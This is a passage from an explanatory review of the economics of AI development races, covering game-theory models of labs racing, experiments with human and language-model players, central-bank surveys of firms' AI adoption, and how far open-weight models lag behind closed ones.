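A firm can safely keep to a slower pace only if it would notice its rival speeding up. Labs often use their newest models internally before releasing them, so Fudenberg and Koh add to their model a delay between reaching a capability and revealing it. A firm that secretly races during the delay gains a lead before its rival can respond, and keeps that lead after the rival starts racing too.

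At low hazards pacing is impossible, however quickly a firm discovers that its rival is cheating, and at high hazards it is possible even if discovery is delayed. In between, pacing works only if the delay is short enough. In the example with a hazard of 0.9, a firm earns 0.400 by pacing. By cheating, it earns 0.345 if its rival finds out at once and 0.417 if its rival never does. Cheating becomes more profitable than pacing when the delay reaches about 0.6 time units in the model. An outside evaluator who works inside each lab and reports on its progress would shorten the delay.

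In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh study firms that can stop development but can't restart it. Only further development is dangerous in this model, so the risk ends when both firms stop. If they can observe each other perfectly, they stop at the latest when the profit from advancing a little further no longer justifies the extra hazard. Competition can move that point to a much higher level of development. In one example, a firm's profit depends on its own technology and on its share of a prize. With the paper's values, development stops at a level of 1.0 if speed doesn't affect the shares, and can reach about 3.5 if it does. The hazard at the stopping point rises from 0.3 to 0.8.

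Now suppose that news of a rival's stop arrives after a random delay. If the average delay is long enough, the firms may never stop, which makes disaster certain. A firm that stopped first would lose ground while its rival continued, and the danger would remain until the rival heard the news. If the news arrives quickly enough, the firms always stop eventually, though each would prefer the other to stop first.

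Fudenberg and Koh then add distrust by letting each firm suspect that its rival is a fanatic who will never stop. If trust is low, the firms race until disaster strikes. If it is moderate, they may stop at once or race to disaster. If it is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. Faster news doesn't always help when trust is moderate, because a firm then loses less by waiting for the other to stop first. Some improvement in transparency can therefore rule out an early stop, and only a larger improvement makes one possible again.

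Armstrong and colleagues found that information usually makes a race more dangerous, which seems to conflict with these results. However, Armstrong's teams learn how strong their rivals are and then choose a safety level once, so they can use the information only to decide how much risk to take. Fudenberg and Koh's firms instead see what their rivals do and can respond, which makes cheating less attractive. An evaluator that reported whether a lab was keeping to an agreed pace would discourage cheating in the same way. A league table that showed every lab how close its rivals were could do harm if the labs had no agreement.

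### Putting numbers on the race

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much faster labs would go in a race than under a common rule. The calculation covers a "takeoff", the time between an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three labs each choose what share of their computing power to use for making AI more capable. Each uses 5% for safety research and the rest to serve customers.

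Danger comes both from having a powerful model and from training a stronger one. Safety knowledge reduces both risks. It builds up over time, so a slower lab knows more when it reaches each level of capability. A catastrophe at any of the three labs destroys what all of them hope to gain. Arriving early improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize.

| Arrangement | Computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
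|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Labs race, but each counts all the risk that its own research adds | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Labs choose separately, but speed doesn't affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |

The common rule maximises the labs' joint profits and, like Fudenberg and Koh's calculation, leaves out any harm to the public.

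To see why the labs race, consider how much safer an extra month must make the takeoff before a lab will accept the delay. Under the common rule, the month must cut the total hazard by 0.25 percentage points, enough to make up for receiving the profits later. A racing lab demands a cut of

*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π,

where *N* is the number of labs, *r* is the monthly discount rate, π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain, and κ is how strongly a head start improves the odds of winning it. With three labs, *r* at 0.25%, π at one half and κ at 0.075, this comes to about 8.3 points. The labs' wish to be paid sooner accounts for 0.25 of these. Another 0.5 arises because each lab counts only a third of the risk it adds, and the remaining 7.5 come from the contest for the prize.

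The contest's share of the increase in the chance of catastrophe depends on which of the two causes is removed first, because they strengthen each other. Removing the contest first lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the improvement that a common rule achieves. If each lab first counts all the risk it adds, removing the contest afterwards accounts for only 39% of the improvement. The average of the two shares is 65%. Gan also tried a 25% chance of catastrophe for the racing labs, which lowered the average to 44%.

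Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research, and chose the value of κ, the strength of the contest, to produce that share rather than measuring it. The 18 months is therefore an assumption, not evidence that racing labs would go that fast. Halving κ gives a takeoff of 29 months and a 49% chance of catastrophe, while doubling it gives about 15 months and 81%.

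For takeoffs shorter than about 13 months, the fit fails because no value of κ leads the labs to use half their computing power for research. A short takeoff packs the same danger into fewer months, so a lab reduces its exposure more by hurrying through them. If κ keeps its original value, labs in a 9-month or 12-month takeoff still race, putting as much computing power as they can into capability research. The fit also fails if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, and Gan reports that surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5 to 10%. Those surveys weren't about a takeoff at full speed, where the figure would presumably be higher, but 75% still looks like a very pessimistic starting point.

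The direction of the results is more reliable than their size. Racing was more dangerous than the common rule in every case Gan reports, and restraint by one lab achieved less than restraint by all three. If one lab adopts the slow pace of the common rule, its rivals cut their research share only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe is still 57%. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful, since in their model a credible commitment by one firm should lead its rivals to slow down too. In Gan's model, rivals may speed up after a small act of restraint if the prize is small compared with what a lab keeps after losing.

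Requiring more safety research is much less effective without a common rule on speed. If every lab must use 25% of its computing power for safety research, racing labs put all the rest into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 54%. With the same share for safety and a common rule on speed, it would be 4%. Gan therefore expects safety audits of the kind in the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement from September 2026, to reduce danger without slowing the race.

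Gan's most surprising result is that sharing research could slow the race. If all three labs published their findings on capabilities immediately, they would slow to the pace of the common rule, because none could get ahead and each would bear all the risk that its own work added. In practice, labs publish late and keep much secret, and publishing would also help foreign competitors, whom Gan leaves out.

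### Who bears the disaster and what caution costs

In all five models, a disaster hurts every firm, whichever one causes it. The models differ in how caution slows a firm down and in whether firms can respond to each other.

| Model | What caution means | Can firms respond during the race? |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | A lower score in the race | No |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Less money for speed | No |
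| Fudenberg and Koh, on pacing | Slowing down so that safety can catch up | Yes, at once or after a delay |
| Fudenberg and Koh, on stopping | Stopping for good | Yes, at once or after a delay |
| Gan | Less research, so that safety knowledge has time to build up | No, each lab keeps to one research share |

A shared disaster gives a firm a weak reason to be careful. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes an extreme case, in which each competitor faces the same loss from a catastrophe whether it deploys AGI first or second. The loss therefore cancels out when a competitor decides when to deploy, and even an enormous catastrophe doesn't deter anyone. This result holds if a firm's restraint doesn't affect whether the disaster happens. It fails in Fudenberg and Koh's model because a pause by the leader lowers the danger for both firms and may lead its rival to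 pause as well.

A disaster that ruined only the firm that caused it would be a much stronger deterrent. Gan's calculation gives a rough idea of the difference. When each lab counts all the risk that its own research adds, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 33%, even though the labs still compete for the prize. Many failures of AI products are closer to this case, because lawsuits and lost customers fall mainly on the company responsible. The same is true of most firms that only use AI. For example, a bank that automates its lending carelessly pays for much of the damage itself, and its competitors may even gain. These models are therefore a poor guide to whether competition makes such firms careless.

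The other common assumption is that safety work slows a lab down. This is reasonable when a lab has to choose between releasing a finished model and testing it for another month, but less so when the same work makes a model both safer and more useful, as it may when customers want software that follows instructions and doesn't invent facts. Armstrong and colleagues, Fudenberg and Koh, and Gan all leave out customers who would pay more for a safer product. Competition for such customers could make labs more careful in some ways, though probably not about disasters that no customer expects to suffer.

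### Is it a prisoner's dilemma?

People often describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. A report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon for the research organisation RAND uses the term in its title, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) identifies this structure as central to the case for racing and disputes it, partly because one side's decision to race makes the other more likely to race too.

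A blog post called *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* makes the objection with simple arithmetic. Two sides can each build a superintelligent AI or pause. If neither builds, both get 0. If the winner keeps control of its AI, it gains *W* and the loser loses *W*. The winner loses control with probability *q*, in which case both sides lose *D*. If both build, each has an even chance of winning. The table gives one side's expected payoff when *W* is 1 and *D* is 9.

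| What the two sides do | If *q* is 5% | If *q* is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0 | 0 |
| Only this side builds | +0.5 | −1.0 |
| Both build | −0.45 | −1.8 |
| Only the other side builds | −1.4 | −2.6 |

At 5% this is a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by building, whether the other pauses (+0.5 against 0) or builds (−0.45 against −1.4). At 20%, each side still does better by building if the other builds, but it does better by pausing if the other pauses. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they work together and will settle for a rabbit if they doubt each other. Katzke and Futerman (2024) reach a similar conclusion about states and call the situation a "trust dilemma".

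The game changes when (1 − *q*)*W* = *qD*, or *q* = *W*/(*W* + *D*). If a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. The post is partly a reply to Hunter Ash, who argued online that deterrence can't work for AI unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". By this formula, 50% is the right threshold only for someone who thinks a disaster is only as bad as winning is good.

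A stag hunt can still end in a race. If each side expects the other to build, building is the best choice for both, and when *q* is near the threshold, even a little doubt that the other will pause is enough to make building the better choice. When *q* is 20%, a side should pause only if it thinks the other is at least 44% likely to pause, and when *q* is 11%, it needs to be about 90% sure. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whom the post quotes, thinks any agreement would be "extremely unstable" because the temptation to break it would be too great. The post accepts that verification and assurance are the hard part, but argues that neither side would want to break an agreement if it was sure the other would keep it.

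That depends on both sides being above the threshold. If one side thinks the chance of disaster is 2%, or cares less about a disaster, it will build even if it is certain the other will pause. A commenter on the post points out that a leader who hopes AI will cure ageing may value winning very highly. The author replies that this probably doesn't influence governments but might influence the heads of labs. The chief executives who have publicly put the risk at 10% or more may be above the threshold, but that also depends on how they weigh a disaster against success, which they haven't quantified.

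Fudenberg and Koh's results suggest that the race between firms could be any of three games. When the hazard is low, both firms earn more by racing, so they face no dilemma, whatever the public may think. At intermediate hazards, the firms are in a stag hunt if each can see what the other is doing. If they can hide their progress for too long, each gains by secretly breaking an agreement that would benefit both, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. In the earlier example, this happens when progress stays hidden for about 0.6 units of time. An evaluator who revealed progress sooner could restore the stag hunt, though the firms would still have to trust each other enough to start cooperating.

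## Laboratory experiments in which players race

The mathematical models assume that competitors work out their best choice, which real people may not do. For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited several hundred people online to race in pairs in a game of the same kind.

### The rules, and one short race

Each player ran an imaginary technology company. In every round, both players simultaneously chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later one. Whoever had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

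Players also earned points in each round. If both chose Safe, they earned 1 point each, and if both chose Unsafe, they earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. Choosing Unsafe therefore earned a player 1.4 points more than choosing Safe, whatever the other player did.

At the end, the winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of the winner's moves that were Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the pair's group. Players who tied faced the same risk, but a player who lost outright faced none.

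Suppose Ana and Ben play five rounds with a maximum risk of 60%.

| Round | Ana | Ben | Points earned (Ana, Ben) | Total steps (Ana, Ben) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safe | Safe | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 2 | Unsafe | Safe | 2.4, 0.6 | 2.5, 2 |
| 3 | Safe | Unsafe | 0.6, 2.4 | 3.5, 3.5 |
| 4 | Unsafe | Unsafe | 2, 2 | 5, 5 |
| 5 | Unsafe | Safe | 2.4, 0.6 | 6.5, 6 |

Ana wins by half a step and has 108.4 points. Three of her five moves were Unsafe, so she has a 36% chance of losing all her points, and her expected earnings are about 69 points. Ben keeps his 6.6 points for certain. If he had chosen Unsafe in the last round, he would have tied, and his expected earnings would have been about 37 points. A player who is about to lose has little to protect, so an unsafe move is attractive even when the risk is high.

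Both players can do well by being careful. In a race of average length, two players who always choose Safe can expect 59 points each. Two who always choose Unsafe can expect 61 each if the maximum risk is 10%, but only 27 if it is 60% and 7 if it is 90%. But a single Unsafe move is enough to beat a rival who always chooses Safe. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 60%, that move carries a 7% chance of a setback and wins the whole prize.

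### What the players did

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected players to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected a player's general appetite for risk, which they measured with a choice among six gambles, to predict how often that player chose Unsafe. The data supported neither prediction. Players chose Unsafe about 56% of the time at both risk levels, although at 90% two players who always chose Unsafe could expect to lose nearly everything.

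The researchers then added the group with a maximum risk of 10%, which chose Unsafe 64% of the time. This may mean that people respond to risk when the difference is large enough, but the group also played later than the others, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the group with a maximum risk of 60%. The difference in how often people chose Unsafe was no longer statistically significant after controlling for nationality, age, sex and appetite for risk.

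With their predictions unsupported, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people. Such exploratory results are weaker evidence than a successful prediction, because anyone who looks for enough patterns will find some by chance. The clearest pattern was that players tended to choose Unsafe after their opponent had done so. The coefficient was 0.607, which corresponds to an odds ratio of e^0.607, or about 1.8. A player who would otherwise have had a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe would have a 65% chance after an unsafe move by the opponent. (This estimate is for players who had themselves just chosen Safe.)

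Some of this association may arise because some pairs are more reckless than others, which would make one player's unsafe moves predict the other's even if neither reacted to the other. In a model that allowed for such differences, the coefficient fell to 0.282, an odds ratio of 1.3, and narrowly missed statistical significance.

The evidence about falling behind, the subject of the paper's title, is weaker still. When both players had just chosen Safe, each extra step of lead reduced a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. That result was barely significant (p = 0.048), and it was no longer significant when the analysis left out the player's first move (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those who were ahead chose it again slightly more often. Players get ahead by choosing Unsafe, so the leaders include many of the most reckless people, which could hide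 any calming effect of a lead.

### Why the race can't isolate competition

Every player in this experiment competed with a rival for the same prize, so the results can't show that competition causes unsafe choices. The extra 1.4 points per round might have tempted people into these choices even without an opponent.

A setback in the game also hurt only the player who suffered it, whereas the disaster that people fear from AI would hurt everyone. A player could avoid the risk by deliberately losing. When the maximum risk is 90% and the opponent always chooses Unsafe, a player who does the same can expect 7 points. A player who chooses Safe once and Unsafe from then on finishes half a step behind, faces no setback and can expect about 17. Losing an AI race would not protect anyone from a shared disaster, so the game's setback is more like an ordinary product failure.

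The players were also not managers. Their average age was 28, they stood to win a few pounds, and they had no engineers or regulators to answer to. Experiments with real firms are better evidence of how managers respond to rivals, but they rarely measure danger.

### Contests with more rivals or bigger prizes

Earlier experiments did vary the competition, using simpler contests with no story about technology. In *No guts, no glory* (Eriksen and Kvaløy, 2015), 192 Norwegian students began each of 15 rounds with 100 points and could bet any number of them in a lottery. A bet had a one-in-five chance of returning four times its size (ten times in one version) and was otherwise lost. Whoever finished the round with the most points won a cash prize.

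The best choice was always to bet nothing. If the other three members of a group of four all bet, a player who bets nothing wins whenever all three lose, which happens 51% of the time, while a player who bets wins the lottery only 20% of the time. But students in pairs bet 18 points on average, and students in groups of four bet 37. When groups of four also heard the winner's total after each round, they bet just over 50. The higher the last winner's total, the more the others bet in the next round. Players who had just won the contest tended to bet less.

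Eriksen and Kvaløy conclude that competition itself causes excessive risk-taking, but learning could explain part of the result. In the first round, pairs bet an average of 31 points and groups of four bet 40, a difference that was not statistically significant. In the last five rounds, pairs averaged 15 and groups of four averaged 36. Against a single opponent who gambles, a player who bets nothing wins 80% of the time, so students in pairs may just have learned sooner that betting nothing is the best strategy.

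Taking risks can also be the sensible choice, depending on the prizes. In *Winning ways*, Fang, Ke and colleagues (2024) let 336 students in Wuhan design their own gambles. A student's score had to average 9, but the student decided how widely it could vary. For example, a student could choose a certain 9, or a 25% chance of 36 and a 75% chance of zero. A computer then drew each student's score and awarded prizes by rank. The table shows the average spread (standard deviation) of the gambles they chose.

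| Players | Prizes, from last place to first | Spread of scores |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10, 130, 130, 130 | 3.8 |
| 4 | 10, 100, 140, 150 | 4.1 |
| 4 | 10, 70, 130, 190 | 5.4 |
| 4 | 10, 30, 90, 270 | 5.9 |
| 4 | 10, 10, 10, 370 | 9.2 |
| 2 | 10, 370 | 6.2 |
| 6 | 10, 10, 10, 370, 370, 370 | 6.0 |

In four-player contests with the same total prize, students took more than twice as much risk when the winner took nearly everything as when only the last-place player lost out. Adding two rivals to a contest with one large prize also increased risk-taking, as measured by the spread, from 6.2 to 9.2. But six players competing for three large prizes took no more risk than two players competing for one, contrary to the theory Fang and colleagues were testing. This suggests that rivals increase risk-taking mainly by making a large prize harder to win. If so, more AI developers would mean more risk-taking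 in a winner-take-most market, but not necessarily in one with room for several successful firms.

The way prizes are divided can also limit risk-taking. In *Grind or Gamble?* (Andersson, Holm and Wengström, 2019), participants could pay to improve their average performance, make it more variable, or both. They spent substantial amounts on variability when the winner took all. Offering prizes at three levels curbed this spending, though imperfectly.

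How a lead affects risk-taking depends on whether the competitors' gambles succeed or fail together. If the outcomes are independent, the follower has good reason to gamble and the leader has good reason not to. But if the outcomes are closely linked, the leader can protect its lead by making the same gamble as the follower. Nieken and Sliwka (2008), in *Risk-Taking Tournaments*, tested a theory of this kind with pairs of players, who mostly behaved as it predicted. AI companies that all bet on the same untested method might be in the second situation, in which being ahead gives a company no reason to be cautious.

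These contests provide better evidence than the AI race does that the form of competition affects risk-taking. But they compare one contest with another, so they don't show whether people take more risks when they compete than when they don't. The gambles also endangered nobody. In the Wuhan experiment, gambling didn't even lower the average score, so willingness to gamble there is not the same as willingness to build something dangerous.

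### Language models in the same race

Companies may leave some competitive decisions to AI, which may not behave as people do. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), including Fernández Domingos and Han, had seven language models play the two-player AI race against copies of themselves. They compared 60 runs by each model with 340 by people, counting each player's side of a race as one run.

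Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The rate was 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 22% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and 33% for Claude Opus 5. GPT-5.4-nano was close to people at 54%, and three Gemini models from Google ranged from 73% to 83%.

Each model was also far more uniform than the human players. Pham and colleagues used a program to sort the runs into eleven typical patterns of play. People displayed all eleven, while every run by Claude Opus 5 fell into one of two. It chose Unsafe nearly every time when the risk was low and almost never when it was high. That is close to the most profitable strategy for two players who behave alike, and the model responded to danger much more sensibly than people did. The opponent's last move was the best predictor of the next move for both people and Claude Sonnet 5, but two of the Gemini models responded mainly to the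 stated level of risk.

A change in the instructions could outweigh all of this. The researchers gave the model six descriptions of the company's executive, ranging from very cautious to very willing to take risks. Switching from the most cautious description to the least cautious raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Adding rivals had no consistent effect. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe between 16% and 27% of the time and GPT-5.4-nano between 84% and 87%, and neither rate rose steadily as the group grew.

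It isn't clear how well the models understood the game. The main comprehension test used a different and much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but correctly worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. This is weak evidence about a stronger model such as Claude Opus 5, but it shows that plausible moves don't prove a model understands the game.

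A company that delegated competitive decisions to AI would therefore be setting its level of risk, perhaps without realising it, when it chose a model and wrote the instructions. It could make the system careful by adding one sentence, and a board afraid of falling behind could just as easily make it reckless. If competitors used the same model with similar instructions, they might all become careful or all become reckless, whereas human managers would probably differ more. Competitors might also use different models, but the models in the experiment played only copies of themselves, so the results don't show whether a careful model would stay careful against a reckless one.

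## Experiments that told firms how many rivals use AI

Economists have run three large experiments on how firms respond to news about their rivals' use of AI. In two of them, at the European Central Bank and the Bank of Italy, researchers asked managers what share of similar firms use AI, told a random half the true share, and then asked everyone about their own plans. Because the split was random, a difference between the two groups' plans that is too large to be a coincidence must come from learning the true share.

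Without that random step, it is hard to know whether firms influence each other. *Epidemic effects in the diffusion of emerging digital technologies*, which covers more than 380,000 firms in Germany, Austria and Switzerland, found that AI adoption is related to a firm's links with other firms. But connected firms might adopt AI at the same time because the same cheap tool suits them all. Correlations with managers' beliefs can mislead in the same way. In the Italian survey, firms that expected more of their rivals to adopt AI were more likely to plan to adopt it themselves, yet giving firms new information about rivals had no clear effect on their AI plans.

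Strategic complementarity, where a firm wants AI more because its rivals are getting more of it, can have two sources. The firm may fear falling behind, or it may conclude that AI works because so many similar firms are paying for it. Only the fear of falling behind makes adoption a race, since even a monopolist with no rivals could learn from firms elsewhere that AI works.

### What European firms planned to spend

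*Innovation without borders?* (Baumann, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment added to a regular European Central Bank survey in November and December 2025. The analysis covers 3,316 firms in twelve countries. A senior executive at each firm guessed what share of firms of the same size and sector had invested in AI by June 2025, both at home and in Germany, France and Italy. Half of the executives then heard estimates of the actual shares from an earlier round of the survey. Some of these estimates were rough, such as the 0% for large Greek construction companies, which came from only three firms.

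Most firms had underestimated how many of their rivals use AI. The paper's summary for general readers puts the average gap at more than 20 percentage points, but its introduction gives 14 points for domestic rivals and 7 for foreign ones. The survey's averages fit the introduction much better, since firms guessed about 16% for their own country and the true average was about 28%. The larger figure may be the average size of all errors, whether too high or too low, though the paper doesn't explain it.

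The information raised the share of domestic rivals that firms expected to invest in the next year from 23.6% to 27.9%. It also raised the share of their own investment that they intended to put into AI by about a fifth, to 10.13%, compared with 8.33% for firms that did not receive the information.

To measure how strongly firms respond to each other, Baumann and colleagues in effect compared firms that started with the same mistake. Suppose two firms both guess 10 points too low, and only one hears the true figure. If that firm then expects the share of its rivals investing to be 8 points higher and plans to put 4 points more of its own budget into AI, the response is 4/8, or 0.5. Across the sample, the response to domestic rivals was 0.57, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.24 to 0.90.

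Every informed firm heard both the domestic and the foreign figure. Some had been wrong mainly about their own country and others mainly about the foreign ones, so the researchers could separate the two effects. The response to foreign rivals was −0.22 and not statistically significant, and a positive response of more than about 0.1 is unlikely. European firms therefore seem to care much more about competitors at home than abroad, even in a single market. The survey didn't cover beliefs about American or Chinese firms, so it provides little evidence about rivalry between states.

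### Why Italian firms' AI plans barely moved

Cullen, Faia and colleagues (2025), in *The Innovation Race*, ran a similar experiment with about 3,000 Italian firms. The information had no significant effect on firms' plans to use AI, but it made them more likely to plan to use robots.

| | European study | Italian study |
|---|---|---|
| Time of survey | November–December 2025 | February–May 2025 |
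| Information given | Share of similar firms that had invested in AI | Share of similar firms using AI or robots, or expecting to by the end of 2024 |
| Question about plans | What share of investment will go to AI in the next 12 months? | Will the firm use each technology by 2027? |
| Plans of uninformed firms | 8.3% of investment | Predictive AI 48%, generative AI 52%, robots 38% |
| Effect of the information | +1.8 points | Predictive AI +2.1 points (not significant), generative AI −0.2 (not significant), robots +6.7 |

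The two AI results conflict less than they seem to. The Italian estimates are imprecise, with 90% confidence intervals that include increases of up to 7 points for predictive AI and 5 for generative AI. The studies also measured different outcomes. If a firm already planned to use AI and decided to spend twice as much on it, the European study would record a change but the Italian one would not. When Baumann and colleagues looked only at whether firms planned to invest in AI at all, they found no significant effect either. About three quarters of the uninformed firms already planned to invest something, so there was less room for an increase.

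The message to Italian firms may also have weakened the effect, because it gave a single figure for AI and robots together. A manufacturer who learned that 59% of large metal and engineering firms used one or the other had good reason to think mainly of robots. Timing may matter too, since most Italian firms using AI in early 2025 did so in a limited or experimental way, and Cullen and colleagues suggest that managers may hesitate to follow rivals who are still experimenting. Nationality is a less likely explanation, because the European study found a larger response in Germany, France and Italy than in the other nine countries, though the difference was not significant.

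The robot result, with a p-value of 0.029, is open to doubt because it was one of three outcomes and Cullen (2025), in *An Experiment on AI Adoption*, registered the study only after the team had analysed the first answers. The result looks stronger when the analysis accounts for how wrong each firm's guess was likely to have been. In that analysis, each extra percentage point in the share of rivals a firm expected to adopt AI or robots raised its own chance of planning to use robots by 0.70 percentage points (standard error 0.20). Baumann (2025), in *Innovation Across Borders*, registered the European study three weeks before the survey began, which makes its main result harder to dismiss as the best of many attempts.

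### Fear or learning?

If firms respond because they fear falling behind, they should respond more strongly where competition is stronger. Baumann and colleagues found some signs of this. The response to domestic rivals was 0.80 in markets divided among many firms and 0.42 in markets dominated by a few. It was also larger among firms that export little and so depend more on customers at home. But in some of these subgroups the information changed beliefs too little to give reliable estimates, and the difference between 0.80 and 0.42 is well within the margin of error.

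In the Italian results for robots, by contrast, the response was slightly larger in concentrated markets (0.73) than in less concentrated ones (0.57), but that difference isn't significant either. Cullen and colleagues conclude that learning must play some part, since firms responded even where they faced little competition.

Menkhoff's experiment in Germany comes closer to separating the two sources. The plan, registered in 2024 as *Firms' AI Adoption*, was to divide about 6,000 firms into three groups. One would receive no information, another would read about studies in which AI had raised productivity, and the last would learn how many firms in its industry used AI. The second group would learn that AI works, but nothing about its rivals.

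Menkhoff (2025) reports in *Belief Updating and AI Adoption* that telling firms how many rivals use AI raised their opinion of its potential to increase productivity. Where the respondent had a lot of authority over decisions, this higher opinion made the firm more likely to have adopted AI a year later. This favours learning as an explanation, because firms acted on a better opinion of the technology.

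News about rivals also had effects of its own. Firms that already used AI cut their prices, the clearest competitive reaction in any of the three experiments. Firms that had not yet adopted AI became more optimistic about their business. They may have taken the news mainly as a sign of what AI could do for them, since managers who had just realised that competitors were pulling ahead would presumably have become gloomier.

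### Whether adoption feeds on itself

Suppose a government subsidy persuades some firms to invest in AI. Their rivals notice and invest too, the first firms respond to that, and so on. Whether this process fades depends on the response, *r*, which is the number of points by which adoption rises when firms expect one more point of adoption by their rivals. If the subsidy itself adds 1 point, the total increase is

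1 + *r* + *r*² + *r*³ + … = 1 / (1 − *r*), provided that *r* is between 0 and 1.

With *r* at 0.57, the total would be 2.3 points. More than half of that would come from firms reacting to each other, with each round of reactions smaller than the last. If *r* were above 1, the rounds would grow until nearly every firm had invested or something else stopped the process.

The European result can't go straight into this formula, because the 0.57 links two different quantities, the share of rivals that invest anything in AI and the share of a firm's own budget that goes to AI. We also need to know how many more firms start investing when the average budget share rises by one percentage point. If that number is *k* percentage points of all firms, the response to use in the formula is 0.57*k*, and the process fades only if *k* is below about 1.75.

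The study doesn't measure *k*, which could be above or below that limit. If all the extra money comes from firms that were already investing, *k* is zero and the process stops after one round. At the other extreme, all the money comes from newcomers. Uninformed firms that planned to invest in AI intended to put about 11% of their budgets into it on average. If newcomers did the same, another 9% of firms would have to start investing to raise the overall average by one point. Then *k* would be 9 and the response about 5, so adoption would snowball.

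Looking only at whether firms invest at all avoids this problem, because both quantities are then shares of firms. Baumann and colleagues' estimate measured this way is 0.54, but its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.2 to 1.3, so it is compatible with both no response and a snowball. The Italian estimates for AI are 0.02 and 0.07, with upper limits of about 0.5, so firms' responses to rivals would at most double the effect of a subsidy. The Italian estimates have a similar flaw, though, because the firms were thinking about rivals' use of robots as well as AI. A process that fades seems more likely than a snowball, but these experiments can't settle which one occurs.

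Any chain reaction would also be slow, because firms respond to what they think their rivals are doing. European firms' guesses were hardly any higher in countries where many firms had invested than in countries where few had. Even when firms heard the true figure, they moved their estimates only about a third of the way towards it.

### Plans, caution and panic

Both central-bank studies measured plans, which are easier to change than budgets. Some executives may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted, but that would not explain why Italian firms raised their plans for robots and not for AI. Cullen and colleagues intend to check what the Italian firms did a year later. So far only Menkhoff has followed firms for that long.

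None of the three experiments measured caution. A firm that raises AI's share of its investment from 8% to 10% might spend the extra money on training staff and checking the AI's output, or on software that answers customers unsupervised. The experiments therefore provide some evidence that firms do more with AI when they learn that more rivals use it than they expected, but no evidence that firms become careless.

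The results also count against the idea that businesses in general are afraid of being left behind. Frightened managers would probably overestimate how many rivals use AI, but 93% of uninformed Italian firms underestimated it, and the average guess was 24.6 percentage points too low. In the European study, firms in every country thought that German, French and Italian firms were investing more than firms in their own country, yet information about those foreign firms didn't change their plans.

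In the European study, firms that didn't use AI barely raised their planned spending on it when they learned that more domestic rivals used it than they had thought. Those that had underestimated the share of rivals using AI by 20 percentage points planned to put only about 0.4 points more of their budgets into it, compared with about 3.5 points more for firms already using AI. Firms with little or no AI most often said that it wasn't useful to them or that they lacked the skills.

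The firms in these experiments are mostly small, ordinary businesses. More than half of those in the European study had fewer than 15 workers. The directors of large companies or AI labs may be far more worried about their rivals. Firms may also be calm partly because they don't know what their competitors are doing, in which case more of them could plan to use AI as they find out.

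## How quickly rivals match a leading model

Estimates made in 2026 of how long rivals take to match a leading model range from about six weeks to ten months. Some of this variation arises because rivals match some skills faster than others, but much of it comes from how people measure the lag.

### Measuring a lag

A lag is the time between a leading model first reaching a given score and a follower reaching it. A single test covers only a few skills, so Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many tests in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch estimates how hard each test is and how capable each model is, so it can compare models given different tests.

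OpenAI's GPT-5 came out on 7 August 2025 and scores 150.0 on this index. Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi K2.6 passed it about 8.4 months later, on 20 April 2026, with a score of 151.6. The first closed model to score at least that high was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which came out on 18 November 2025 and scores 153.5. Counting from that date, Kimi K2.6 was five months behind.

Both figures are right, but they measure different things. Kimi's developer took 8.4 months to match GPT-5, while five months is how far back you have to go to find a time when the best closed models were no better than Kimi K2.6. Most published lags are measured the second way.

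Small differences in score may also be due to chance, so Epoch recalculates the scores many times from random samples of the test results. It treats an open-weight model as level with a closed one if the open-weight model scores higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. By this lenient rule, open-weight models were four months behind on average between January and May 2026. The average would be six months if Epoch required the open-weight model's actual score to be higher.

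A lag also grows by a day every day until the follower releases something better, so developers who quote it on release day give the smallest figure. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used a different index and found that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026 and 93 days behind by 3 December.

### Epoch's estimates
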